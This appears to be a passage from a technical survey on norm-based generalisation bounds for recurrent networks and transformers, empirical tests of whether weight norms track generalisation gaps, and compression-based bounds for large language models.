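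These equivalences require activation functions for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The sigmoid and tanh functions in an LSTM lack this property because they level off for large inputs. The inequality between the sum of squares and the product still holds for the LSTM's weight matrices, but scaling one matrix up and another down by the same factor changes the function the network computes.

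## Sequence models: norm terms in recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processing a text of $T$ tokens is a deep network with $T$ layers that share one weight matrix, so the product of layer norms is that matrix's norm raised to the power $T$. A transformer has the same number of layers however long the text is, and its attention layers average over tokens, so the length of the text affects its generalisation bounds much less.

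### One matrix applied at every step

The simplest recurrent network keeps a hidden state $h_t$, which starts at zero, and computes

$$h_t=\tanh(Uh_{t-1}+Wx_t),\qquad y_t=Vh_t.$$

The tanh function maps every number to a value between −1 and 1 and, like the ReLU, never moves two numbers further apart. Errors therefore grow as in a feed-forward network, but with the same spectral norm $\|U\|$ at every step. After $k$ steps, a difference of $\epsilon$ between two hidden states has become at most $\epsilon\|U\|^k$. Over 35 steps, an error can grow by a factor of 28 if $\|U\|=1.1$, but shrinks to at most a fortieth of its size if $\|U\|=0.9$. Reducing every entry of $U$ by 5% divides $\|U\|^{35}$ by about six.

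Rounding the entries of $U$ causes a new error at every step. The early errors have the most time to grow, and the growth factors add up to a geometric series:

$$S_T=1+\|U\|+\dots+\|U\|^{T-1}=\frac{\|U\|^T-1}{\|U\|-1}.$$

Over 35 steps, $S_T$ is about 10 for a norm of 0.9, 35 for a norm of 1 and 271 for a norm of 1.1.

These are worst cases, because $\|U^k\|$ can be far smaller than $\|U\|^k$. For example, the matrix $U$ that maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(1.1x_2, 0)$ has spectral norm 1.1, but applying it twice gives zero.

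### Recurrent norms below, at and above 1

Chen, Li and Zhao (2019), in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep the power from dominating the bound in two ways. They approximate the class by a grid of weight settings, whose spacing must shrink as $S_T$ grows. The logarithm of the number of grid points is roughly the number of weights times $\ln S_T$, so the power enters the bound inside a logarithm. They also use the fact that a tanh state with $h$ units is never longer than $\sqrt h$, whatever the weights.

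For $m$ independent sequences with input vectors of length at most 1, their bound on the gap at step $T$ is, up to constants and further logarithms,

$$\frac{d\,\|V\|}{\gamma\sqrt m}\;\min\left\{\sqrt d,\;\|W\|\,S_T\right\}\sqrt{\ln\left(T\sqrt d\,S_T\right)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin and $d$ the square root of the number of weights. The table compares it with a bound that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. Every entry is a multiple of $1/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, with logarithms and the norms of $V$ and $W$ left out.

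| Spectral norm of $U$ | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | $d$ | $dT^2$ |
| Exactly 1 | $dT$ | $dT^2$ |
| Above 1 | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | $dT^2\|U\|^T$ |

Chen and colleagues also trained such a network, with 128 hidden units, on the WikiText language-modelling corpus and measured its norms. The spectral norm of $U$ was 2.68 and the sequences had 56 tokens, so $\|U\|^T$ is about $9\times10^{23}$. Their own versions of the bound that use Frobenius or (2,1) norms also contain $S_T$ outside the logarithm, so they are equally useless for this network.

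The bound in the formula is much smaller, but still vacuous. With $d=128$, the value they use, it is about $11{,}300\,\|V\|/(\gamma\sqrt m)$. If $\|V\|$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, it falls below 1 only with more than 128 million sequences, or 7.2 billion tokens. The value 128 is also low, because their definition of $d$ includes the output matrix, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens would raise it to almost 2,000.

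The Frobenius norm of $U$ was 13.7, 5.1 times its spectral norm. For a random matrix of the same size, the ratio would be about 5.7, so training had added little of the structure that would make a norm-based bound tighter than one based on the number of weights.

These bounds also differ in how much they shrink when the weights do. Halving $U$ in the WikiText network would divide Zhang and colleagues' bound by $2^{56}$, or about $7\times10^{16}$, but would lower the main term of Chen and colleagues' bound by only about 37%. Both bounds are valid, so a steep dependence on the norm in one of them is not evidence that a penalty on $U$ would help. A norm below 1 also has the drawback that the influence of earlier tokens on the hidden state fades.

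In an LSTM, gates with values between 0 and 1 multiply the stored information. The forget gate $g$ sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate $r$ how much new content enters, and the output gate $o$ how much of the memory is visible in the hidden state. Chen and colleagues replace $\|U\|$ in the series outside the logarithm with

$$\beta=\max_j\left\{\|g_j\|_\infty+\|U_c\|\,\|r_j\|_\infty\,\|o_j\|_\infty\right\},$$

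where $U_c$ is the recurrent matrix for new content and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest entry of a gate at step $j$. If these largest entries are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, a matrix with $\|U_c\|=2$ gives $\beta=1$. Without gates, the same norm would give a factor of $2^{35}$ over 35 steps. But $\beta$ depends on the gates' values on actual text as well as on the weights, and a single unit with all its gates open is enough to push it above 1. The norms of the gates' own recurrent matrices appear only inside the logarithm.

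### Why averaging limits the effect of length

An attention head receives $T$ token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_T$, which we assume have length at most 1. To compute its output at a position with vector $x$, it gives each token a score $s_j=x_j^\top W_{QK}x$, where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. The softmax turns the scores into averaging weights $p_j$, and the output is $\sum_jp_jW_Vx_j$, where $W_V$ is the value matrix.

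Because the $p_j$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, the output is never longer than the longest of the vectors $W_Vx_j$. Their sum could be up to $T$ times as long. Errors are averaged in the same way, so if rounding $W_V$ moves each of these vectors by at most 0.01, it moves the output by at most 0.01, however many tokens there are.

Rounding $W_{QK}$ changes the averaging weights themselves. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, limit this effect with the inequality

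$$\sum_{j=1}^T|p_j-p'_j|\;\le\;2\max_j|s_j-s'_j|.$$

The left-hand side adds up the changes at all $T$ positions, but the right-hand side contains only the largest change in any one score. If every score moves by at most 0.01, the changes in the averaging weights sum to at most 0.02, so the output moves by at most 0.02 times the length of the longest vector $W_Vx_j$.

What remains is to count how many approximate matrices the proof needs. Edelman and colleagues choose a list that is accurate on every token in the training set at once. There are $mT$ such tokens, and the logarithm of the list's length contains a factor of $\ln(mT)$. Dividing the permitted error optimally between $W_V$ and $W_{QK}$, as in the spectral-complexity proof, gives a bound for one head of order

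$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mT)}{m}}\left(\|W_V\|_{2,1}^{2/3}+\big(\|W_V\|\,\|W_{QK}\|_{2,1}\big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

apart from other logarithms and the norms of later weights. The bound thus uses the (2,1) norms of both matrices and the spectral norm of the value matrix, which limits how far a change in the averaging weights can move the output.

### Removing the length altogether

*Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2023) removes the $\ln(mT)$ by approximating the matrix itself instead of its outputs on particular tokens. If $\hat W$ is within Frobenius distance $\epsilon$ of $W$, then $\hat Wx$ is within $\epsilon$ of $Wx$ for every vector $x$ of length at most 1, so the number of tokens no longer matters.

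For this they limit the (1,1) norm of $W_{QK}$, the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. For the value matrix and the matrix after it, they limit the sum of absolute weights into any one unit, the quantity that Bartlett used in 1996. For the final readout vector they limit the ℓ1 norm. If all these limits except the one on $W_{QK}$ are 1, the main term for a single layer with token vectors of dimension $d$ is of order

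$$\|W_{QK}\|_{1,1}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d^2+1)}{m}},$$

up to another logarithm. If $W_{QK}$ is the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, this falls below 1 only with more than 29 million sequences.

Removing the sequence length from the bound can make the bound larger overall. With a billion training tokens and $d=1{,}000$, replacing $\ln(dmT)$ with $\ln(2d^2+1)$ under the square root lowers the bound by about 28%. But the new bound uses the matrix's (1,1) norm instead of its (2,1) norm, and the (1,1) norm is about 32 times larger if all the entries have the same size. Trauger and Tewari also have a version with the (2,1) norm, but it limits the ℓ1 norm of each token vector, which can also be about 32 times the ℓ2 norm.

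An ℓ2 penalty doesn't control the (2,1) norm or the (1,1) norm well. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 1 can have a (2,1) norm of 32 and a (1,1) norm of 1,000. Someone who took the theorem literally would penalise the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares.

To check the claim about length, Trauger and Tewari trained a single-layer transformer on sequences of zeros and ones, with 300 training examples at each of ten lengths from 20 to 200. The label was the majority value at nine fixed positions. Neither the largest generalisation gap in five runs nor the largest sum of absolute weights showed a trend with length. This agrees with the theorem but does not test the norm term, because they did not vary the norm separately.

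A bound can also regain its dependence on text length through the weight norm. For a head to give half its attention to one token out of 1,024 when the others have equal scores, that token's score must exceed theirs by $\ln 1{,}023$, or about 6.9. If token vectors have length at most 1, $W_{QK}$ must then have a spectral norm of at least about 3.5. Each doubling of the text raises the required lead by about 0.69. Edelman and colleagues proved that if the norms have no limit, the capacity of even a fixed-size attention head grows at least as fast as $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens.

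### Stacking attention layers

With several layers, products of norms reappear. Suppose every token vector entering a layer moves by at most $\epsilon$. The change in the vectors being averaged moves the head's output by up to $\epsilon\|W_V\|$. Each score also moves by up to $2\epsilon\|W_{QK}\|$, because both token vectors in it have changed. The softmax inequality doubles this, so the new averaging weights move the output by up to $4\epsilon\|W_V\|\|W_{QK}\|$. With $W_C$ for the matrix after the activation function and an activation slope of at most 1, a layer can multiply an error by

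$$\|W_C\|\,\|W_V\|\,\big(1+4\|W_{QK}\|\big).$$

If all the spectral norms are 1, this factor is 5, and an error in the first of twelve layers can grow $5^{11}$ times, or about 49 million times. Reducing $\|W_{QK}\|$ to 0.1 lowers this growth to about 40 times. Trauger and Tewari adapt this argument from Edelman and colleagues. Trauger and Tewari's multi-layer bound does not depend on sequence length, but it grows exponentially with depth.

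Unlike real transformers, their model has no residual connections, and it replaces layer normalisation with a projection that shortens long vectors but leaves short ones unchanged. Layer normalisation also lengthens short vectors, which can amplify errors.

### The bounds of 2026

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, try to improve the bound's dependence on the number of sequences $m$ from $1/\sqrt m$ to $1/m$. They use offset Rademacher complexity, which penalises functions with large values by subtracting a multiple of each function's mean square from its correlation with the random signs. The norm-based version assumes independent sequences and limits on the (1,1) norms. It has no length term but contains the same product over layers.

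The faster rate does not follow from the printed proof, which takes a logarithm twice. The general theorem uses the logarithm of a covering number at scale $\delta$. Under the norm limits, this logarithm is $Q/\delta^2$, where $Q$ combines the norms, but Li and colleagues use $\ln(Q/\delta^2)$. With $Q/\delta^2$ instead, the bound is a multiple of $Q/(m\delta^2)$ plus a multiple of $\delta$, and the best choice of $\delta$ gives a rate of only $m^{-1/3}$. For a million sequences, $m^{-1/3}$ is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for $1/\sqrt m$.

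The second version limits the ranks of the matrices, and its covering numbers allow a $1/m$ rate up to logarithms. However, it contains an unspecified constant for each matrix. To cover all matrices of rank $r$ and width $h$, that constant must grow with $h$, because specifying such a matrix takes about $2hr$ numbers. The result is then close to a count of the weights in low-rank form.

In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove a bound that depends on the number of weights, regardless of their size. For a transformer with $L$ layers, $N$ weights, input length $T$ and a single yes-or-no output, the VC dimension is at most of order $LN\ln(TN)$. They also construct transformers whose VC dimension reaches order $LN\ln(TN/L)$, which shows that it can grow with input length. In the construction, the input text contains every pattern of $B$ bits, one at each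 position, and an attention lookup retrieves the pattern that the weights specify. With 1,025 positions, one lookup can determine ten labels.

The theorem covers transformers with hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens, and without layer normalisation. Yang and colleagues avoid softmax because it can simulate sigmoid units, for which the known VC bounds are much worse. For 12 layers, 124 million weights and 1,024 tokens, the bound is about 38 billion sequences, ignoring constants. A corpus of 10 billion tokens contains about 10 million sequences of that length. The bound allows the weights to be any real numbers, so shrinking them doesn't change it.

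*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) limits numerical precision instead of norms. If each weight can take only 65,536 values, the model class is finite, and the natural logarithm of its size is about 11 times the number of weights. The guarantees require independent strings of uniformly random letters and a target that a small transformer can represent exactly.

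| Bound | Measure of the weights | Effect of depth | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | (2,1) and spectral norms | Product over layers | $\sqrt{\ln(mT)}$ |
| Trauger and Tewari | (1,1) and other norms | Product over layers | None |
| Li and colleagues, norm version | (1,1) norms | Product over layers | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Number of weights | Proportional to $L$ | $\ln T$ |
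| Henry and colleagues | Number of weights and precision | Through the number of weights | Longer training strings can help |

None of the three papers from 2026 evaluates its bound for a trained language model.

### Sequences, tokens and dependence

In all these theorems, the number of examples $m$ counts independent sequences. A million tokens cut into sequences of 35 make about 28,600 examples, so $1/\sqrt m$ is 0.0059. If each token counted as an example, it would be 0.001. Even a bound with no length term therefore grows with the sequence length $T$ when the number of tokens is fixed, because doubling $T$ halves $m$ and multiplies the bound by about 1.4.

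Even the sequences are rarely independent, because practitioners usually cut them from longer documents. If the million tokens come from 1,000 articles and only the articles are independent, $1/\sqrt m$ is 0.032.

For a single, fixed model, the effective sample size lies between the number of sequences and the number of tokens. If the losses on any two tokens in a sequence have a correlation of 0.01, the average loss over 1,000 such tokens varies as much as an average over 91 independent ones. But this calculation doesn't carry over to a whole class of models. Yang and colleagues also study training sequences that contain a prompt of $T$ tokens and the correct next token at each of $T'$ further steps, where the goal is to get the last token right. In the worst case, any learning method still needs at least about $LN\ln((T+T')N/L)$ sequences, so the extra tokens in each sequence do not reduce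 the number of sequences required.

Longer sequences can still be more informative. Henry and colleagues bound the error on long strings by a multiple of $1/(m\,a)$, where $m$ is the number of training strings and $a$ is the probability that a training string is long and varied enough to expose the relevant behaviour. With an alphabet of two letters and a threshold of ten informative steps, $a$ is about 0.001 for strings of length 10 and 0.59 for length 20. At a fixed number of tokens, doubling the length from 10 to 20 divides the bound by about 300. Doubling it again to 40 raises the bound by 18%, because the number of strings halves while $a$ rises only from 0.59 to nearly 1.

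Existing theorems for dependent data don't yet give useful bounds for language models. Chen and colleagues describe the problem as "largely open" and discuss two approaches. Rakhlin and colleagues' sequential Rademacher complexity allows each example to depend on earlier ones, but the bound grows exponentially with a network's depth even when the weights are normalised. Kuznetsov and Mohri assume that dependence fades with distance and treat well-separated blocks of data as nearly independent. If blocks of 1,000 tokens alternate with gaps of the same length, a million tokens provide only 500 blocks. Text may need much longer gaps, because a name on the first page of a novel can help predict a word on the last page.

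### From a bounded loss to cross-entropy

The recurrent bound and the VC bound apply to the share of wrong predictions, which is a poor measure for language modelling. Because text is unpredictable, even a perfect model often ranks another token above the one that comes next. A large share of training tokens therefore has a small or negative margin, and a margin bound is at least as large as that share. The error rate also does not determine perplexity.

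Cross-entropy has a bounded slope, so Trauger and Tewari extend their complexity bound to predicting one masked word per sequence. A vocabulary of $K$ tokens multiplies the bound by about $\sqrt K$, or 224 for 50,000 tokens. But the theorem that turns complexity into a bound on the generalisation gap also assumes that the loss is bounded.

Limiting the norms can put a maximum on the loss. If the last layer's input has length at most 1 and the weight vector for each token has norm at most 5, every score lies between −5 and 5. With 50,000 tokens, the loss is then at most about $\ln50{,}000+10$, or 20.8 nats. Raising the norm limit to 10 raises the maximum to 30.8 nats and increases the confidence term in the same proportion, much as for linear predictors. The loss has no such maximum when the weights can be any real numbers, as in the theorem of Yang and colleagues.

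## Do measured norms follow the generalisation gap?

A bound can be far too large and still be useful if networks with a larger bound also have a larger generalisation gap. Researchers have tested whether this holds mostly on image classifiers, because they can train thousands and measure each one's gap. In these tests, the ℓ2 norm of the weights is almost useless for ranking networks by their gap, and the spectral bound is often larger for networks with a smaller gap. Some other measures do better, but none works in every setting.

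### True labels and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested their spectral bound by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They trained it once with the true labels and once with random labels, using plain stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. The generalisation gap, test error minus training error, was about 0.3 with true labels and 0.9 with random ones. The product of the layers' spectral norms was also larger with random labels, but the ℓ2 norm of the weights did not follow the gap.

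The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. Bartlett and colleagues also divided each training example's margin by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs. The distribution of these normalised margins settled during training, and it was clearly worse for random labels than for true ones. Without the normalisation, the distributions for random and true labels looked similar.

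As mentioned earlier, ℓ2 regularisation did not visibly improve these margins, even though they had distinguished true labels from random ones. That finding comes from training on CIFAR-10 with three penalty strengths spanning a factor of 100.

Random labels can also test whether regularisation limits what a network can memorise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. An Inception network, a type of convolutional image classifier, reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, about the same as guessing. With weight decay, Inception still fitted the random labels perfectly, but AlexNet failed to converge.

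On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels without regularisation and 87.8% with weight decay. Even with ordinary weight decay, the function class is therefore so rich that a Rademacher bound covering all of it is close to vacuous.

The same penalty can still help with true labels. On ImageNet without data augmentation, weight decay lowered the training accuracy from 99.5% to 90.6% but raised the test accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%. The gap shrank from 40 percentage points to 23. Data augmentation without weight decay or dropout gave a higher test accuracy of 73.0%. On CIFAR-10, weight decay changed test accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points, depending on the network and the augmentation.

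Zhang and colleagues also give an example without a deep network. They fitted the labels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a kernel method, which is a linear predictor on fixed features. They chose the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. It had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390, but the test error fell to 0.6%. The linear bound multiplies the weight norm by the input norm, which preprocessing can also change, so this example is evidence against using the weight norm alone to predict generalisation, not against the whole bound.

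The rank of the weight matrices may be more informative about generalisation than their norms. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the random-label experiment with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM. The inner layers had low rank when trained on true labels and much higher rank when trained on random labels. The results for the LSTM were similar, although it did not fit the random labels perfectly. The rank-based bounds of Ledent and colleagues are tighter when the weight matrices have low rank.

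### Norms that grow with the training set

More training data should lower both the test error and a good bound on it. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that norm-based bounds can rise instead. They trained five-layer ReLU networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data had comparable margins.

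| Quantity | Growth with $n$ training examples | Effect of 16 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | Falls by 70% |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | At least $n^{0.4}$ | Triples |
| Product of spectral norms | $n$ | Rises 16-fold |
| Spectral bounds | At least $n^{0.68}$ | Rise 6.6-fold |

They computed the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues. A rough calculation explains the last row. The product of spectral norms contributes an exponent of 1. If all five layers grow equally, each spectral norm grows like $n^{0.2}$, so the ratio of the distance from initialisation to a layer's spectral norm adds 0.2. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ subtracts 0.5, leaving 0.7. A bound based on the number of weights would have fallen to a quarter of its value, because its numerator does not depend on the data.

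Measuring the weights from a different point does not solve the problem. Their distance from zero also grew with $n$, and so did the distance between two networks trained from the same starting weights on separate datasets. However, the bounds behaved better with larger batches, and Nagarajan and Kolter did not focus on training with weight decay.

### A case in which every uniform bound fails

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence, which requires a bound to hold for every function in a class at once. They constructed a learning task in which this requirement makes the bound nearly vacuous, even when the class contains only predictors returned by training.

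Each input has two parts, $x=(x_1,x_2)$. The first part carries the label, with $x_1=2yu$ for a fixed vector $u$ of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second part is Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions, where $D$ is much larger than $n$, and its length is about $\sqrt{32}$. A linear predictor starts at zero and takes one gradient step that adds $yx$ for every training example. Its weights are therefore

$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

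On a new example, the first part of the input contributes $y\langle w_1,x_1\rangle=4$ to the margin. The new noise is nearly orthogonal to the training noise, so the second part contributes almost nothing and the prediction is correct. For a training example, $w_2$ contains a copy of that example's noise, so the second part adds about 32 and the margin is about 36.

If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set but keep the labels and the informative part, the margin on each example becomes about $4-32=-28$, so the predictor gets every example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered dataset is as likely as the original. A uniform bound can exclude a small share of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for all predictors. It cannot exclude every predictor's altered dataset, because together these datasets are as likely as the original training sets. The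 bound must therefore allow for a predictor with an expected error near 0 but an error of 1 on one typical dataset.

The usual norm bound fails here. The weight norm is about $6\sqrt n$, the input norm about 5.7 and the training margin about 36, so the ratio $XW/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ stays at about 0.94 instead of shrinking as $n$ grows. By the theorem, describing the trained weights more precisely cannot improve the bound.

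Nagarajan and Kolter's result applies to bounds that limit the difference between expected and training loss in both directions, as the standard techniques do. In their construction, the loss on the altered dataset is higher than the expected loss, and a one-sided bound would not have to cover that case. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, fail in their examples.

A neural network trained in the ordinary way showed the same behaviour. Its task was to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network had two layers and 100,000 hidden ReLU units, and its test error fell roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ as the training set size $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, although as a set they were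 as typical as the training data.

### Ranking thousands of networks

The experiments so far vary one or two things at a time. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. Three settings for each gave 2,187 convolutional networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10 until cross-entropy reached about 0.01. They discarded the few that did not reach it. Repeated runs and a second dataset, of photographed house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks.

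They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, which is the share of network pairs that the measure and the gap rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random guessing would score 0. Because a measure could score well just by tracking depth, they also computed a controlled average, $\Psi$, from comparisons in which only one of the seven settings changed.

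The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, then adds the products over all paths. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can damage the fit to the training data, and the version in the table scales the change to each weight's size. The table's last three columns use only pairs that differ in the setting named.

| Measure | Overall $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | Dropout | Weight decay | Depth |
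|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.76 | −0.07 | −0.91 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.83 | −0.67 | 0.53 |
| ℓ2 norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.52 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The ℓ2 norm put about 54% of pairs in the right order, slightly better than chance, while the spectral bound got only about 23% right. The spectral bound was still informative about the gap, mostly because it tracked depth, but its correlation with the gap had the wrong sign. Measuring the weights from zero instead of from their initial values made that correlation less negative.

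In the dropout column, more dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but tended to increase the ℓ2 norm. A method can therefore reduce overfitting while making the weights larger, which bears directly on the puzzle about language models.

Weight decay did seem to reduce the gap in these networks. Practitioners expect more weight decay to give a smaller gap, and ranking the networks by the weight decay coefficient alone on that basis gave a correlation of 0.74 with the gap. The norm that weight decay is supposed to reduce had a correlation of only 0.12 in the same comparisons. This suggests that a smaller overall norm explains little of the benefit.

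Jiang and colleagues considered testing each measure by adding it to the training loss as a penalty. They decided against this because a penalty can make training harder, and because gradient descent may already control the measure without one. A penalty that failed to improve generalisation would therefore not prove that the measure is irrelevant. Likewise, if ℓ2 regularisation fails to help a language model generalise, that does not prove that weight norms are irrelevant.

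### Objections to averages and to the search for a tight bound

A measure can correlate well with the generalisation gap on average and still fail completely in some settings. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a theory should be judged by its worst result across the settings it is meant to cover. They trained networks on the same two datasets, without dropout, and varied the learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size. They then compared pairs of combinations that differed in only one of these settings, using ten random seeds for each combination.

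Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they also discarded comparisons in which the difference between the gaps was too small to distinguish from noise. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between widths remained. Many of the apparent successes and failures in the earlier averages may therefore have been noise.

All 24 measures failed this stricter test, because each predicted the wrong direction for every pair of seeds in at least one comparison. On average, however, the path norm again did well and the spectral measures did poorly. Norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate, and most measures correctly predicted that more data would help. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms had the problem that Nagarajan and Kolter found, rising with the amount of data, but mainly in small, shallow networks.

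Even a reliable correlation between weight norm and the generalisation gap would not show that shrinking the weights improves generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the norm of a support vector machine's solution can predict its error well, even though rescaling the trained weights does not change its predictions.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that if a model class is rich enough, no formula that uses only the training set, the trained model and the class can give a tight bound for every learning algorithm and data distribution. When the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, any such estimate of the expected error is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of combinations of algorithm and distribution.

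Very different distributions can produce the same training set. A network that fits all its training labels may predict unseen inputs correctly under one distribution and be wrong half the time under another. A formula that depends only on the training data and the weights must give the same number in both cases, even though the generalisation gap differs.

Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers the spectral, Frobenius and path-norm bounds for large networks, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. The theorem does not rule out a bound that is tight for natural images or text, because these are a tiny part of the range of distributions it covers. Such a bound would need an assumption about the data or the training algorithm, and a weight norm does not provide one.

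### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

The path norm was the most successful norm in the large comparisons, but its value can depend heavily on the optimiser. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on between 100 and 50,000 images of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated around 0.1. With Adam at 0.001, it was between $10^5$ and $10^6$ on small training sets and four orders of magnitude lower on large ones. The test error barely changed between the three set-ups.

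Whether the path norm rose or fell during training also depended on the optimiser. Once the network had fitted all its training labels, the norm fell slowly under gradient descent with momentum but kept rising under Adam at the same learning rate. Dividing by the margin did not remove the difference. A measure can be useful for comparing networks trained in the same way but meaningless for comparing those trained with different optimisers.

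Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, extended the benchmark of Jiang and colleagues to corrupted test images. Across three convolutional architectures, norm and margin measures gave mixed results, while many sharpness measures correlated positively with the gap on both clean and corrupted images. In a separate test, they used each measure to choose a network with a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered images. On a scale from 0 for the best available network to 1 for the worst, the best sharpness measure scored 0.13, clean validation accuracy 0.18 and random choice 0.39. A low score does not guarantee high accuracy, because a network that does badly on both sets can also have a small gap.

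### Norm growth in T5

Comparable rankings for language models are missing, but there is evidence about how their norms change during training. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2021) examined saved checkpoints of T5, a transformer that Google trained on web text. The ℓ2 norm of its weights grew throughout pretraining, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

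Their theory connects this growth with a simpler class of functions. Scaling up the weights widens the differences between attention scores, so the softmax concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. In the limit, the transformer becomes what they call a saturated network, whose attention averages only over the tokens tied for the highest score. Saturated transformers can recognise fewer formal languages than transformers in general. A norm bound would instead assign greater capacity to larger weights.

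This gives a concrete reason why the largest function class allowed by a norm limit may be a poor description of the functions that training finds. It does not prove that norm growth improves generalisation, because a single training run cannot separate the effect of the norm from the effect of further training, and the theorem concerns a limit that a real model only approaches.

### Bounds from compression

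The non-vacuous bounds for large language models use the number of bits needed to describe the model. They extend the bound for finite classes from the background section. Give every possible model a binary code, such that no code is the beginning of another, and allow a model with a $b$-bit code a failure probability of $\delta2^{-b}$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. If the loss varies by at most $\Delta$, Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for all models at once,

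$$L(f)\le\hat L(f)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{b\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound does not contain a weight norm. Doubling every weight changes only the floating-point exponents, so the code can stay almost the same length.

But the code must be very short. A model with 124 million weights at 16 bits each takes about 2 billion bits. With 10 million independent documents, the square root is about 8.3, so the bound on the gap is more than eight times the full range of the loss. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would require a code of about 36 kilobytes.

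Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) achieve this kind of compression in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* by restricting training. They start from random weights that a short code can reproduce, and learn only low-rank changes to them. They further restrict these changes to a random low-dimensional subspace and round the results. To keep the cross-entropy loss bounded, they mix the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of the uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, every token then has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss is at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits.

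For a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, their best bound on the expected loss is 12.12 bits per token (a perplexity of about 4,450), compared with 15.62 (a perplexity of 50,257) for uniform guessing. The bound is non-vacuous, but it is much higher than the loss of an ordinary language model, and it applies only to the compressed model.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of tokens as the sample size, instead of the much smaller number of documents. This allows longer codes, and the bounds are non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights. The proof handles the dependence between tokens by conditioning on the text before each one. The guarantee therefore covers the loss on newly drawn next tokens in the training contexts, which is narrower than a guarantee about new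 documents.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) also counts tokens, but uses the measured variance of the loss to tighten the bound. The models it studies are trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so encoding the weights at 4 bits each takes 0.2 bits per training token, whatever the size of the model. The bound improves with scale because larger models have a smaller loss variance and lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded. This explanation does not directly involve the magnitude of the weights.

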